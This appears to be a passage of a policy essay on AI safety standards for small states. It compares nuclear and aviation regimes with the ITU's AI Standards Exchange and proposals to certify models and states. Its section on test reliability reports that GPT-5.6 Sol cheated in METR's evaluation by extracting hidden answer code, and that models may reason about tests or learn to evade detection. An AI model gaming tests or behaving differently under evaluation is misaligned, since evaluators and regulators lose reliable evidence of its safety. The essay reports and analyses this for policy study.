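Russia is lending Bangladesh US$11.9 billion for a nuclear plant that could cost US$12.8 billion, according to Soha's *Nhà máy điện hạt nhân của Bangladesh mang lại bước đột phá* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Arab News puts the total cost at US$11.2 billion, less than the loan, perhaps because of a different exchange rate. Russia also supplies the equipment, the fuel and many of the experts.

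Bangladeshi operators ran the November grid test at the Rooppur nuclear plant with support from the Russian contractor, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *Rooppur’s first grid connection*. In March 2026 officials had warned that the schedule could slip if Russian specialists couldn't travel. In December 2022 Bangladesh turned away a Russian ship carrying equipment for Rooppur because the ship was under American sanctions.

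The dependence will continue after the experts leave. The reactor will need fresh fuel about every eighteen months. Russia agreed in 2017 to take back the used fuel, but in August 2026 the two sides had not settled the commercial terms. Officials told Prothom Alo that the plant can store used fuel safely for up to ten years, so Bangladesh has time to negotiate, but it has no other obvious place to send the fuel.

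Even Bangladesh's nuclear regulator, BAERA, relies on Russia. The law lets it use experts from the organisation that supports the Russian regulator, and the IAEA's reviewers praised its use of technical support at the site. These experts know the reactor design better than almost anyone else, but they come from the country that is selling the plant and lending the money. BAERA needs enough people of its own to question their advice, just as a flag state needs someone who can check a classification society's work.

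The Emirates also depended on foreigners, but on a wider range of them. Korean companies built the plant, former American and European regulators helped to license it, and in 2012 the Emirates signed contracts with six companies for uranium and fuel services. Few newcomers could afford to hire so widely. A poor country usually needs a supplier that brings its own finance, and may then have to accept everything else, including fuel and licensing help, from the same source.

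### How much does the sequence explain?

The Emirates and Bangladesh each worked with the IAEA for years and now have a running reactor, but the Milestones approach may not be the reason. Neither country followed it in the intended order. Phase 2 is meant to prepare a country to choose and contract a supplier, but both had signed with one before their first readiness review.

The age of the regulator doesn't explain much either. FANR was less than three years old when it licensed construction, while BAERA was about four. FANR had experienced people and the money to keep them. The clearest advantage from the order of events was that the Emirates had its regulator reviewed before construction and had time to act on the results.

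The small number of cases makes comparison difficult. By April 2020, 21 countries had hosted a readiness mission, and of these only South Africa had an operating power reactor. The Emirates, Belarus and Bangladesh have since connected reactors to their grids, and Turkey and Egypt have started building. Many of the others have no plant under construction. The IAEA lists changes of government, revised energy forecasts, a lack of finance, public opposition and small grids among the reasons programmes stall.

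Whether a country builds nuclear plants may have little to do with how ready it is. Viet Nam prepared for years, hosting missions in 2009, 2012 and 2014, but cancelled its programme in 2016 for reasons unrelated to its inspectors, largely the cost. It has since revived the programme, passed a new nuclear law in 2025 and hosted another mission.

The countries that finish are also unusual in that they chose to enter and their governments kept paying for ten years or more. Such governments would probably have built better-than-average regulators even without the milestones. South Korea opened its first commercial nuclear plant in 1978, with an American company as the main contractor, long before the IAEA published the milestones approach.

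Suppliers and lenders can also demand preparation. The IAEA suggests that suppliers use the Milestones to judge whether a country is ready. A supplier with a reputation to protect has good reason to check, since an accident at one plant could ruin its sales everywhere. But in Bangladesh the supplier's government was also the main lender, and a long wait for better regulations would have delayed the sale for its own company.

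The IAEA itself found that in several countries work on the plant got ahead of the infrastructure it needed. Building a regulator often takes longer than planned because it depends on parliaments and budgets, while a construction company can keep to its contract. The sequence therefore seems most useful for finding out what is missing, but it can't make a government wait until those gaps are filled.

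Researchers could test more directly whether the sequence of reviews and construction steps matters by using the IAEA's database of its missions' recommendations. For each serious gap, researchers could check whether the country closed it before signing a contract, before pouring concrete, before loading fuel, or not at all. If the sequence matters, countries reviewed before each step should close more gaps in time than countries reviewed afterwards.

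### Should reviews remain voluntary?

One criticism is that the countries that most need a review can refuse it, postpone it or limit what it covers. For example, Belarus built its first nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius and invited the IAEA to review the plant's safety against natural hazards. Lithuania objected that the review left out its main concern, the choice of site.

There have been serious attempts to change the system. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested reviewing a randomly chosen tenth of the world's reactors over three years. Several governments objected, and the action plan that members adopted that September strongly encouraged them to invite reviews but did not require them to. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make owners improve older plants where reasonably possible.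 In 2015 the convention's members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

The IAEA usually replies that each state is responsible for the safety of its own plants. It also argues that some governments request a readiness mission before they have met all the conditions, because they want help finding the gaps, and that they might show much less to an inspector they had not invited. The Agency adds that a government requesting a mission commits to all four steps, including a follow-up 18 to 30 months later.

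Many follow-ups have not happened on time. The IAEA had completed 18 main readiness missions by the end of 2017, but only five follow-ups by April 2020. Some countries had suspended their plans or moved on to the next phase, so not every missing visit is a failure. The Philippines hosted its follow-up in December 2024, six years after its first mission.

The argument about frankness is reasonable before a country has signed a contract, but it is much weaker once construction is under way, when the government has billions of dollars at stake and people in neighbouring countries also have an interest in the result. ICAO's experience also suggests that compulsory reviews can find serious problems if the reviewers can ask for evidence. In Bangladesh, construction had been under way for five years before the regulator had its first full review, and the IAEA had no power to stop the work.

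## What does the AI Standards Exchange offer such countries today?

The AI Standards Exchange does much less than the aviation or nuclear schemes. It is a searchable online list of AI standards, with news and access to courses. A government can use it to find standards, but not to have its regulator reviewed or an AI system tested. Other programmes offer help with policy and training. Several of these started only in 2026, and so far there are announcements but almost no results.

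### How a UN proposal became a database

A UN advisory body proposed an AI standards exchange as the third recommendation of its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). The fourth was a network for building capacity. The exchange would bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and members of a new international scientific panel, according to the proposal as quoted in the American National Standards Institute's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024). Its first task would be to keep a register of definitions and standards. It would also identify gaps, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*.

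Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* a few days later. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* traces the exchange to paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact, which it says proposed one. But those paragraphs don't mention an exchange. In paragraph 58, governments call on standards bodies to work together on AI standards "that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". In paragraph 59, they promise to promote trustworthy AI that respects different languages and cultures, and in paragraph 60 they encourage partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and computing power. These paragraphs could justify an exchange, but they don't specify what it should do, so no government can complain that the database falls short of the Compact.

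The IEC, ISO and ITU proposed the database in New Delhi in October 2024, and the ITU launched it in Geneva in July 2025. The ITU also used the name "International AI Standards Exchange" for a day of meetings held around the launch. The database mainly serves as the register that the UN proposal listed as its first function. The proposal also called for a wider group of people to be involved. The ITU planned a committee to oversee the database, but described its members as only the standards bodies that contribute entries, leaving out companies, civil society and the scientific panel.

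In December 2025 the IEC, ISO and ITU met again in Seoul and issued the Seoul Statement. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) lists its four commitments: to consider the social side of AI when writing standards, to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other, to strengthen an inclusive community around AI standards, and to work with companies on capacity building. The statement contains no deadlines, budget or targets, so it will be hard to tell whether the three bodies have kept these commitments.

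Even attendance at the summit is uncertain. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) forecast more than 300 people from 65 countries. The IEC later reported the same figures as the turnout, but the ITU counted about 270 people from 49 countries, so the IEC may have repeated the forecast. The three organisations don't appear to have held another AI standards summit in 2026.

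### What an official would find there

Suppose a company offers the island's health ministry a chatbot that tells nurses which patients to see first. An official can search the exchange for standards that might apply and filter the results by industry, application and the human activity that the AI system automates. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), ITU staff tried a similar search at the launch and found three health standards from the IEEE, an international association of engineers.

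An entry gives the standard's title, an abstract, the body and committee responsible, the date, and whether the text is in force or still a draft. It may also describe a use case. The exchange doesn't store the documents themselves, although IEEE (2025) calls it a "centralized repository". The official has to follow a link to another website to download or buy the standard. The ITU and the IETF give their standards away, and the IEEE offers some for free. ISO and the IEC normally sell theirs, including most of the standards she is likely to need.

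The ITU doesn't describe any tools for adopting a standard, such as a model regulation or advice on which standards suit a country without an AI laboratory. It doesn't mention test results for particular AI systems either, so the official can't use the exchange to check whether anyone has already tested the chatbot. Some entries cover test methods, and an entry can link to open-source code, but she would need engineers to run the tests. The exchange also has no equivalent of ICAO's audits.

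The database had more than 700 entries at its launch and more than 870 by mid-2026, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. The count includes drafts, technical reports and guides, so the number of finished standards is much lower. Some of the growth probably came from new contributors. The ITU, ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and the IETF supplied the first entries. Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, reports that ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and TTA, a South Korean one, had joined them by July 2026.

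A longer list may not help the official much. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said at the launch that the number of standards often confuses governments, and that some may overlap or be unsuitable. A list of five standards for a health ministry to start with would probably help the official more than another hundred entries.

ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (2026) listed training as "coming in 2026", and by the middle of the year the exchange's website offered access to courses from several standards bodies and other providers. The ITU has reported how many entries the exchange has, but not how many officials have taken a course or used a standard they found there.

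### Which AI standards help with safety?

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, called SC 42, writes most of the general AI standards. They do quite different jobs:

| Standard | Purpose | Status in late 2026 | Free? | Can a company get certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Published 2023 | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify against 42001 | Published 2025 | No | No, it applies to the certifiers |
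| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing how an AI system affects people | Published 2025 | No | No, it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designing conformity assessment schemes for AI | Draft | No | No, it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119 series | Testing AI systems | First part published 2025 | No | Not by itself |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming generative AI | Proposed by April 2026 | Not published | Not yet |
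| ITU-T F.748.44 | Benchmarking foundation models | Adopted March 2025 | Yes | Not by itself |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main AI standard a company can be certified against. An auditor checks whether the company has a policy for AI, has made someone responsible for it, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The certificate covers how the company works. If the chatbot's developer were certified, the health ministry would know that the developer has a process for dealing with errors, but not how often the chatbot sends a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue.

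ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to make these certificates more trustworthy. It sets out what a certification body must know and do before it audits companies against 42001. A government with no AI auditors could use it when deciding which foreign certificates to accept, much as the island relies on accredited laboratories for phones.

The impact assessment standard, 42005, is probably the easiest for the ministry to use itself, because it doesn't require a laboratory. Ministry staff could ask who the chatbot might harm, such as patients who speak a minority language, and what nurses should do when they disagree with it. Answering these questions requires knowing the clinics well, and local staff are likely to know them better than foreign consultants.

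Testing is less developed. At an SC 42 meeting in April 2026, Singapore promoted a standard for benchmarking (giving different systems the same tasks and comparing the results) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). According to *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026), Singapore's officials want results that other people can reproduce and compare. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18 to 36 months as a common time from proposal to publication. On that schedule, the Singaporean standard would appear between late 2027 and early 2029. It is also unclear whether such tests are reliable enough to support a certificate.

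None of the published ISO/IEC standards in the table sets a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to attack a power grid. In a press release for a July conference, ANSI (2026) did announce a panel on a "newly approved framework" for risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI. It did not name the body that approved the framework, so it is hard to tell how much weight a government should give it.

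Standards for AI agents, which do tasks such as sending messages or running software with little supervision, are also at an early stage. In 2025 the ITU noted that the protocols agents use to work together were developed outside the formal standards bodies, and that safety researchers considered existing tests inadequate for risks that emerge from agents. In July 2026 the ITU announced a group to work on verifying agents' identities. Its work could eventually help the island find out who operates an agent that has caused damage, but an agent can still behave dangerously after its identity has been verified.

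### Who writes AI standards?

ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said in 2025 that a third of SC 42's membership came from developing countries. A few low-income countries, including Rwanda and Uganda, have joined as voting members. However, "developing countries" can include large economies with many AI engineers, such as China and India. Membership also doesn't show how many people a country sends or whether they write any of the text.

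China has nearly 400 experts registered for AI work at ISO and the IEC, according to ITHome's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*. They hold 155 registrations in SC 42, with at least one in every working group. The number of people may be lower, since one expert can register for several groups. The Chinese regulator claims that China leads work on 78 international AI standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. Of these, 29 are general and 49 are for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total doesn't show how many are finished or in use. Still, a typical low-income standards body has far too few delegates to follow this work.

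The ITU's governance report describes the same imbalance, in which many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while large technology companies can afford to send staff and have disproportionate influence. This isn't always bad for safety, because company engineers often know how the systems fail. But the companies also have an interest in standards that their own products already meet.

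A poor country can miss drafts that would be useful to it, such as ISO/IEC 42007, which would help a government design its first scheme to test or certify AI systems. According to *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), comments on the draft had to go through a national standards body by 3 November 2026. The island's standards office has nobody who follows SC 42, so its health ministry probably wouldn't have heard about the draft in time to comment.

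### Have poorer countries adopted them?

There is very little public evidence on this. The exchange has a category for national standards, but the information the ITU lists for each entry doesn't include which countries have adopted an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Harmes-Liedtke found in 2022 that ISO didn't publish adoption figures either.

Some low-income countries may well have adopted it, but without a count, we can't compare AI with other fields even on formal adoption. We also lack good evidence on implementation, such as how many companies inspectors have checked in these countries.

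Europe provides a clearer example of adoption. In November 2026, Chinese media reported that European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on data quality for machine learning whose development Chinese experts had led. ITHome's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* calls it an important technical reference for checking AI compliance in more than 30 European countries. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says the EU itself adopted it. The difference matters because European standards bodies can publish a standard without giving it special status under the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act's matching requirements only after the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

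China has also translated 15 of its national AI standards into other languages, including English and Lao, according to 24 Chasa. The Lao translations are a practical help to officials in Laos, who would otherwise have to work from English or another foreign language. They could also encourage Laos to use Chinese national standards even where international ones exist, though there is no evidence yet that it has used either.

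### What help began in 2026?

The ITU announced its AI for Good Lab in July 2026. AI for Good (2026) describes three kinds of support: advice on national policy, training, and access to shared data, computing power and AI models. The Lab builds on an earlier programme in ten pilot countries: Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Only Mozambique was classed as low-income on the World Bank's 2025 list, although several others also have few AI specialists.

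Seizo Onoe, the ITU's head of standardization, says the Lab will connect skills, standards and policy. But standards aren't one of its three areas of support, and the announcement gives no results from the pilot countries. It mentions more than 200 startups from 88 countries in a related ITU programme, but this is another count of participants and doesn't measure results. Zambia would be a good place to look for results, since it already has a way to make international standards enforceable.

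A separate UN project helps governments write national AI strategies. The programme for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, 2026) lists the launch of the "AI Strategy Blueprint" in September, with Lesotho as the first country to use it. The Blueprint is meant to take a government from its first decision to a strategy with a budget. Lesotho's work begins with how to get computing power when energy and water are limited. That is a sensible place to start, but a strategy could take years to lead to any testing or inspection of AI systems.

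China started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is outside the UN system, and its founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). China's president also announced aid for developing countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026).

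Analysts at CEIAS, a European research institute on Asia, disagree about how to interpret WAICO. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, Veronika Blablová calls China's bid to lead AI governance more aspirational than impactful so far, but thinks dismissing it would be a mistake. Another contributor argues that WAICO may not be mainly a body for setting norms, because China puts so much emphasis on development and on sharing the benefits of AI. If that is right, poor countries may have joined for the aid, and we could infer little from their membership about which standards they prefer.

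Singapore's approach is more closely tied to testing. It offers a free toolkit, AI Verify, and runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out ways of testing AI systems. It uses the results when it proposes international standards. Singapore also led work on a voluntary guide to AI governance, which ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published in 2024. In the same year, Singapore and Rwanda produced a guide for small states. A country with limited technical capacity could use all of this without joining anything, but it would still need someone who can run the software and a developer willing to give that person access to its system.

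At an AI summit in India in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration calling for a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The Commons would be voluntary and non-binding, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). It could supply some of the testing tools the exchange lacks, but the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to build or maintain them.

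### Will there be one set of standards?

The United States, China and the European Union want different things from AI standards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, contrasts American support for the market with European regulation and with China's state investment and active work in standards bodies. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, told him that consensus has become much harder to reach.

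The United States mainly wants other countries to buy American systems. Its plan for AI includes exporting "full-stack" packages, according to Brookings, an American research institute. These packages can include everything from chips to finished applications. If the island bought one, many technical standards would come with it, as GSM came with mobile networks. But the island might still have to ask for user protections, as with encryption on GSM.

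The United States still takes part in international standards work, although its government prefers to rely on the market. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and American companies send many experts. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), the United States and China also joined other G20 countries in a statement on emerging technologies in September 2026. The ministers agreed on broad aims, such as innovation-friendly policy and training for workers, which are much easier to agree on than how to test a model.

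China works through both the older organisations and its new one. At the ITU, a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a worldwide testing system. The standard is billed as the first international one for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. A shared system could save small countries a lot of work. But whoever chooses a benchmark's questions strongly influences which systems look safe, so a government that relies on the results should know who chose the questions and what they left out.

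The EU has the most influence over foreign companies, because anyone selling a high-risk AI system there must follow the AI Act. European bodies are writing their own standards to support the Act, including one on quality management, because certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that a product meets the Act's requirements. A small software company in Nairobi might pay for a 42001 certificate to satisfy one customer, then have to pay again to meet the European rules. African clothing exporters had a similar problem when European standards differed from ISO's.

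However, the three approaches overlap. Europe's adoption of a Chinese-led data standard shows that ISO and the IEC can still produce texts that rivals will use. Poor countries don't have to choose one side either. Cameroon, for example, is both a pilot country for the ITU's Lab and a founding member of WAICO. If the Lab and WAICO recommended different tests for the same chatbot, the exchange could list both tests, but Cameroon's officials would have to decide which to trust.

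## Which mechanisms would carry over to AI safety standards?

In a limited-capacity state, AI safety standards could protect people from harmful AI systems that come from abroad, such as a chatbot that wrongly tells nurses which patients to see first. They could also prevent the state from becoming a refuge for companies that want to develop or run dangerous AI where nobody checks their work.

If a medical chatbot imported by an island country fails, most of the harm falls on the island's own patients. The government has a reason to prevent this but lacks information and staff, so it mainly needs help and borrowed expertise. A country that offers AI companies a refuge from regulation can earn fees and attract data centres while most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Training its regulators won't help much if the government profits from leaving companies alone, so preventing refuges calls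 for outside checks and penalties.

Few limited-capacity states could host the training of the most advanced models today, because it takes enormous numbers of chips. But *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a finished model takes much less computing power than creating one. A small state could more easily host a company that runs a stolen or modified model.

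### What the older mechanisms relied on

The mechanisms in other industries relied on some mix of five conditions: an object that inspectors can identify, a point where someone can stop it, a test that gives the same result when repeated, a certifier that others trust, and a penalty for states that fail to enforce the standard. International aviation comes close to meeting all five. An airliner has a serial number and an approved design, it has to land at airports where officials can stop it, and a state that supervises its airlines badly can lose routes.

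An AI system is harder to identify. The island's chatbot combines a foreign developer's model with the supplier's instructions, a list of local clinics and the interface that nurses use. The developer can replace the model without anyone on the island doing anything. One name can also cover several versions. When METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final version and a "railfree" one.

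Governments and developers have some control over access to AI models. A ministry can refuse to sign a contract, and a developer can cut off a customer's access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to restrict market access for general-purpose models. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it privately. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Restricting a closed model may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, unless someone also checks open models before their release.

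A state that supervises AI badly usually faces no penalty. No foreign government closes its market to a country because that country's digital regulator has never carried out an inspection. The remaining two conditions, a repeatable test and a trusted certifier, determine how much a government can learn from a certificate.

### Are AI tests reliable enough for certificates?

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. The "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In the June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by METR's definition. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

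| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a standard banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be allowed under METR's normal rule for scoring cheating and banned under the other two. A standards committee could make results more consistent by choosing one rule, but it might choose the wrong one. Counting cheating as failure, for example, can make a model that often cheats look less capable, even though cheating is itself a warning sign.

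METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested it was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgment seems reasonable, but an inspector on the island couldn't reproduce it by following a checklist.

A repeatable test result may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said results vary more as testers move from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together. Unlike a charger's insulation, an AI model may respond to being tested.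 METR saw a model reason about the evaluation environment, and warns that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Some AI tests are still useful. According to ExecutiveGov, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST says automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with answers that testers can verify. For example, a tester can repeatedly check whether a model recognises the same written descriptions of a stroke. Benchmarks are less suitable when people and software make a decision together, as nurses do with the chatbot.

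Governments are trying to make their AI testing methods more alike. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Kenya, the United States and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers automated tests, in which another language model often does the scoring. The scoring model can change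 too, so testers need to record which version they used.

Countries need common methods before they can accept one another's results, as members of the IEC's scheme do for electrical products, but having common methods doesn't oblige them to accept those results.

### Who could certify an AI system?

The organisations with the most relevant skills depend on developers for access. METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

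In September 2026 more than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to control what they publish and disclose conflicts of interest. They also say an AI company should not own the evaluator, give it other significant business or make its payment depend on the findings. These conditions would rule out some of the conflicts found in ship surveys, though an evaluator might still soften its report to keep its access to the next model.

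That same month, executives of six AI companies signed a document at the White House pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, though NPR describes the steps as voluntary. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A small country could eventually use such audits as evidence if it can read them and they cover the systems it buys.

Accreditation bodies could help by checking evaluators, as they already check laboratories. Galvez reports that Choy Sauw Kook, a director-general at the government agency Enterprise Singapore, told the April meeting of SC 42 that adoption depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation.

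Until the tests improve, certificates could concentrate on how a developer manages risk. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends emphasising governance criteria that stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting technical criteria as AI changes. A certificate based on governance would last longer than one based on a benchmark. The paper also warns that a certificate can become a symbol without enough practice behind it. A training record is much easier to produce than a safe model, so a buyer needs both governance evidence and test results, with the version and date on every result.

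### Which mechanism suits which aim?

| Mechanism | Main conditions it relied on | Protecting people in importing states | Preventing refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free documents and training | Officials with a reason to use them | Useful for buying and monitoring systems | Little use alone |
| Purchased products | A standard that the product needs in order to work | Good for compatibility, unreliable for safety | Little use |
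| Recognition and delegation | An identifiable object and a trusted certifier | Useful for the model, not enough for local use | Useful if the state acts on the findings |
| Audits of states | Agreed duties and evidence of how officials carry them out | Useful, mainly for finding gaps | Useful, but needs a penalty or reward |
| Exclusion | A point of control and a market to lose | Large markets can protect themselves, small ones have little leverage | Promising for companies that need foreign chips or customers |
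| Staged preparation | A slow project and someone able to delay it | Useful for large public purchases | Possible for new data centres |

**Free documents and training** should help more with standards for a hospital's chatbot than with many telecommunications standards, because the ministry already has to make a decision about the chatbot. A course could teach officials to write the contract, examine a foreign test report and record failures. However, a state with ten digital regulators might train two people and lose both to a bank, so it would help to put the essentials in a model contract that their successors can reuse. Training won't solve the problem where a government makes money by offering companies a refuge from regulation, because that government has a financial reason not to adopt the standards.

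**Buying a product** gives a country some safeguards. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, expects countries to rely on "national frameworks applied globally" and on company policies that apply to users everywhere, according to Stokel-Walker. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with a poison, the refusal can protect people in a country whose government has taken no action. But an unsafe chatbot still works, unlike a phone that doesn't follow the GSM standard. A chatbot's safeguards may also fail in the local language, and someone with an open-weight model may be able to remove them.

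**Recognition** is the most useful mechanism for an importer, because the island can't test a model as thoroughly as a large institute can. A foreign report can cover questions that don't depend on the island, such as whether the model helps people write malicious software, but not whether the island's nurses understand the chatbot's advice. Small states could also delegate the local checks to a shared team, as Pacific states do with aviation inspections. But a poor evaluation could mislead every country that accepts it, as the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX did. The island could reduce this risk by comparing reports from two evaluators that don't share a funder.

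**Audits of states** depend less on AI science than certificates for models do. An auditor can ask whether a regulator has the power to suspend a system, who receives reports of failures and what happened to the last ten reports. None of this requires a repeatable test of a language model. But ICAO audits states against duties they have accepted, and AI has no comparable global treaty. According to Stokel-Walker, Lamanauskas considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Willing states could still start with voluntary audits, as they did in aviation and shipping, but the states most likely to become refuges might stay away.

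**Exclusion** gives a large market considerable power over developers, and the EU can already use it. The island has little such power, since losing one small health ministry as a customer would hardly affect a large developer. Exclusion is the most promising mechanism for preventing refuges, because it can deter lax regulation by a government whose companies need foreign chips or customers. It won't stop a criminal group that needs neither, or a developer that gives its model away.

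**Staged preparation** could work in principle for nuclear power because reactors take years to build. But a ministry can buy a chatbot in weeks, and nurses may already use a free one on their phones. The government can still divide a purchase into stages, for example by starting in one clinic. Large data centres also take time to build and need a lot of electricity, so a state has a chance to write licensing rules before one opens, although, as with reactors, nobody can make a government wait until it is ready.

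### Would certifying states prevent refuges?

Trager and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or models, by checking whether each state had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. They suggest judging results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

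They sketch three kinds of licence that a certified state would issue:

- A company would need one to develop and release a model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Their example is 10^24 operations, but they expect the limit to change as algorithms improve.
- The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance, among other things.
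- A large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 suitable chips, would need a licence to operate. It could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

Under the proposal, participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips and other inputs. In the strongest version, a state must impose these restrictions to be certified itself. A government would then have to change its own law to avoid punishing a violator, whereas normally it has to find the political will to punish one and may leave the job to others. An acknowledged risk is that if a major market left, others might follow and the stronger agreement could collapse.

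Suppose a company offers to build a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips on the island. The island's ten regulators couldn't monitor it alone, but they could ask the international organisation to do the technical work. If its inspectors found an unlicensed company training a model there, the island would have to enforce the law, perhaps by suspending the data centre's licence. If the island did nothing, it could lose its certificate and therefore its supply of chips. This arrangement combines delegation with the threat of exclusion, and the monitoring service would make it much cheaper for a small state to take part.

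The proposal has serious enforcement problems. It acknowledges that software is harder to control than aircraft. A customs officer can't look at a bicycle and tell which AI model helped to design it. A company might also use a server in a certified country to disguise a service from an uncertified one. Controls on chips are probably easier to enforce than controls on finished products, because chips are physical objects with a highly concentrated supply chain, but they do less to stop people who run smaller models on hardware they already own.

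The great powers may not agree on the rules. Trager and colleagues think the great powers' interests differ more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, partly because inspections could reveal companies' secrets to rival states. They propose letting each state supervise its own companies while the international organisation checks the system. This protects secrets, but it leaves the most advanced developers supervised by the governments with the most to gain from their success. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start without waiting for everyone. That would be quicker, but countries outside the group might see the standards as protection for its members' companies.

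A poor state could also lose access to useful chips because it has too few regulators, even if no company there does anything dangerous. The proposal includes technical help and a separate effort to share the benefits of AI. The monitoring service would matter more, because advice alone doesn't fill vacancies. To be fair to small states, the organisation would need to provide this service before imposing restrictions.

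Some evidence supports penalties tied to trade. The proposal cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were more likely to achieve their intended effects. But governments may choose such penalties for problems that are easier to solve, so the finding doesn't show that they would work for AI. Certification also wouldn't protect the island's patients from a bad chatbot, because it could show that the developer's home state regulates frontier models, but not whether the chatbot understands someone describing chest pain in the local language.

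### How a small state could check a triage service

Suppose the health ministry chooses a supplier and asks the island's digital regulator for help. The regulator has ten staff, who also handle telecommunications licences, data protection complaints and internet safety. One of them can spend about two days a week on the chatbot, with help from a doctor and several nurses.

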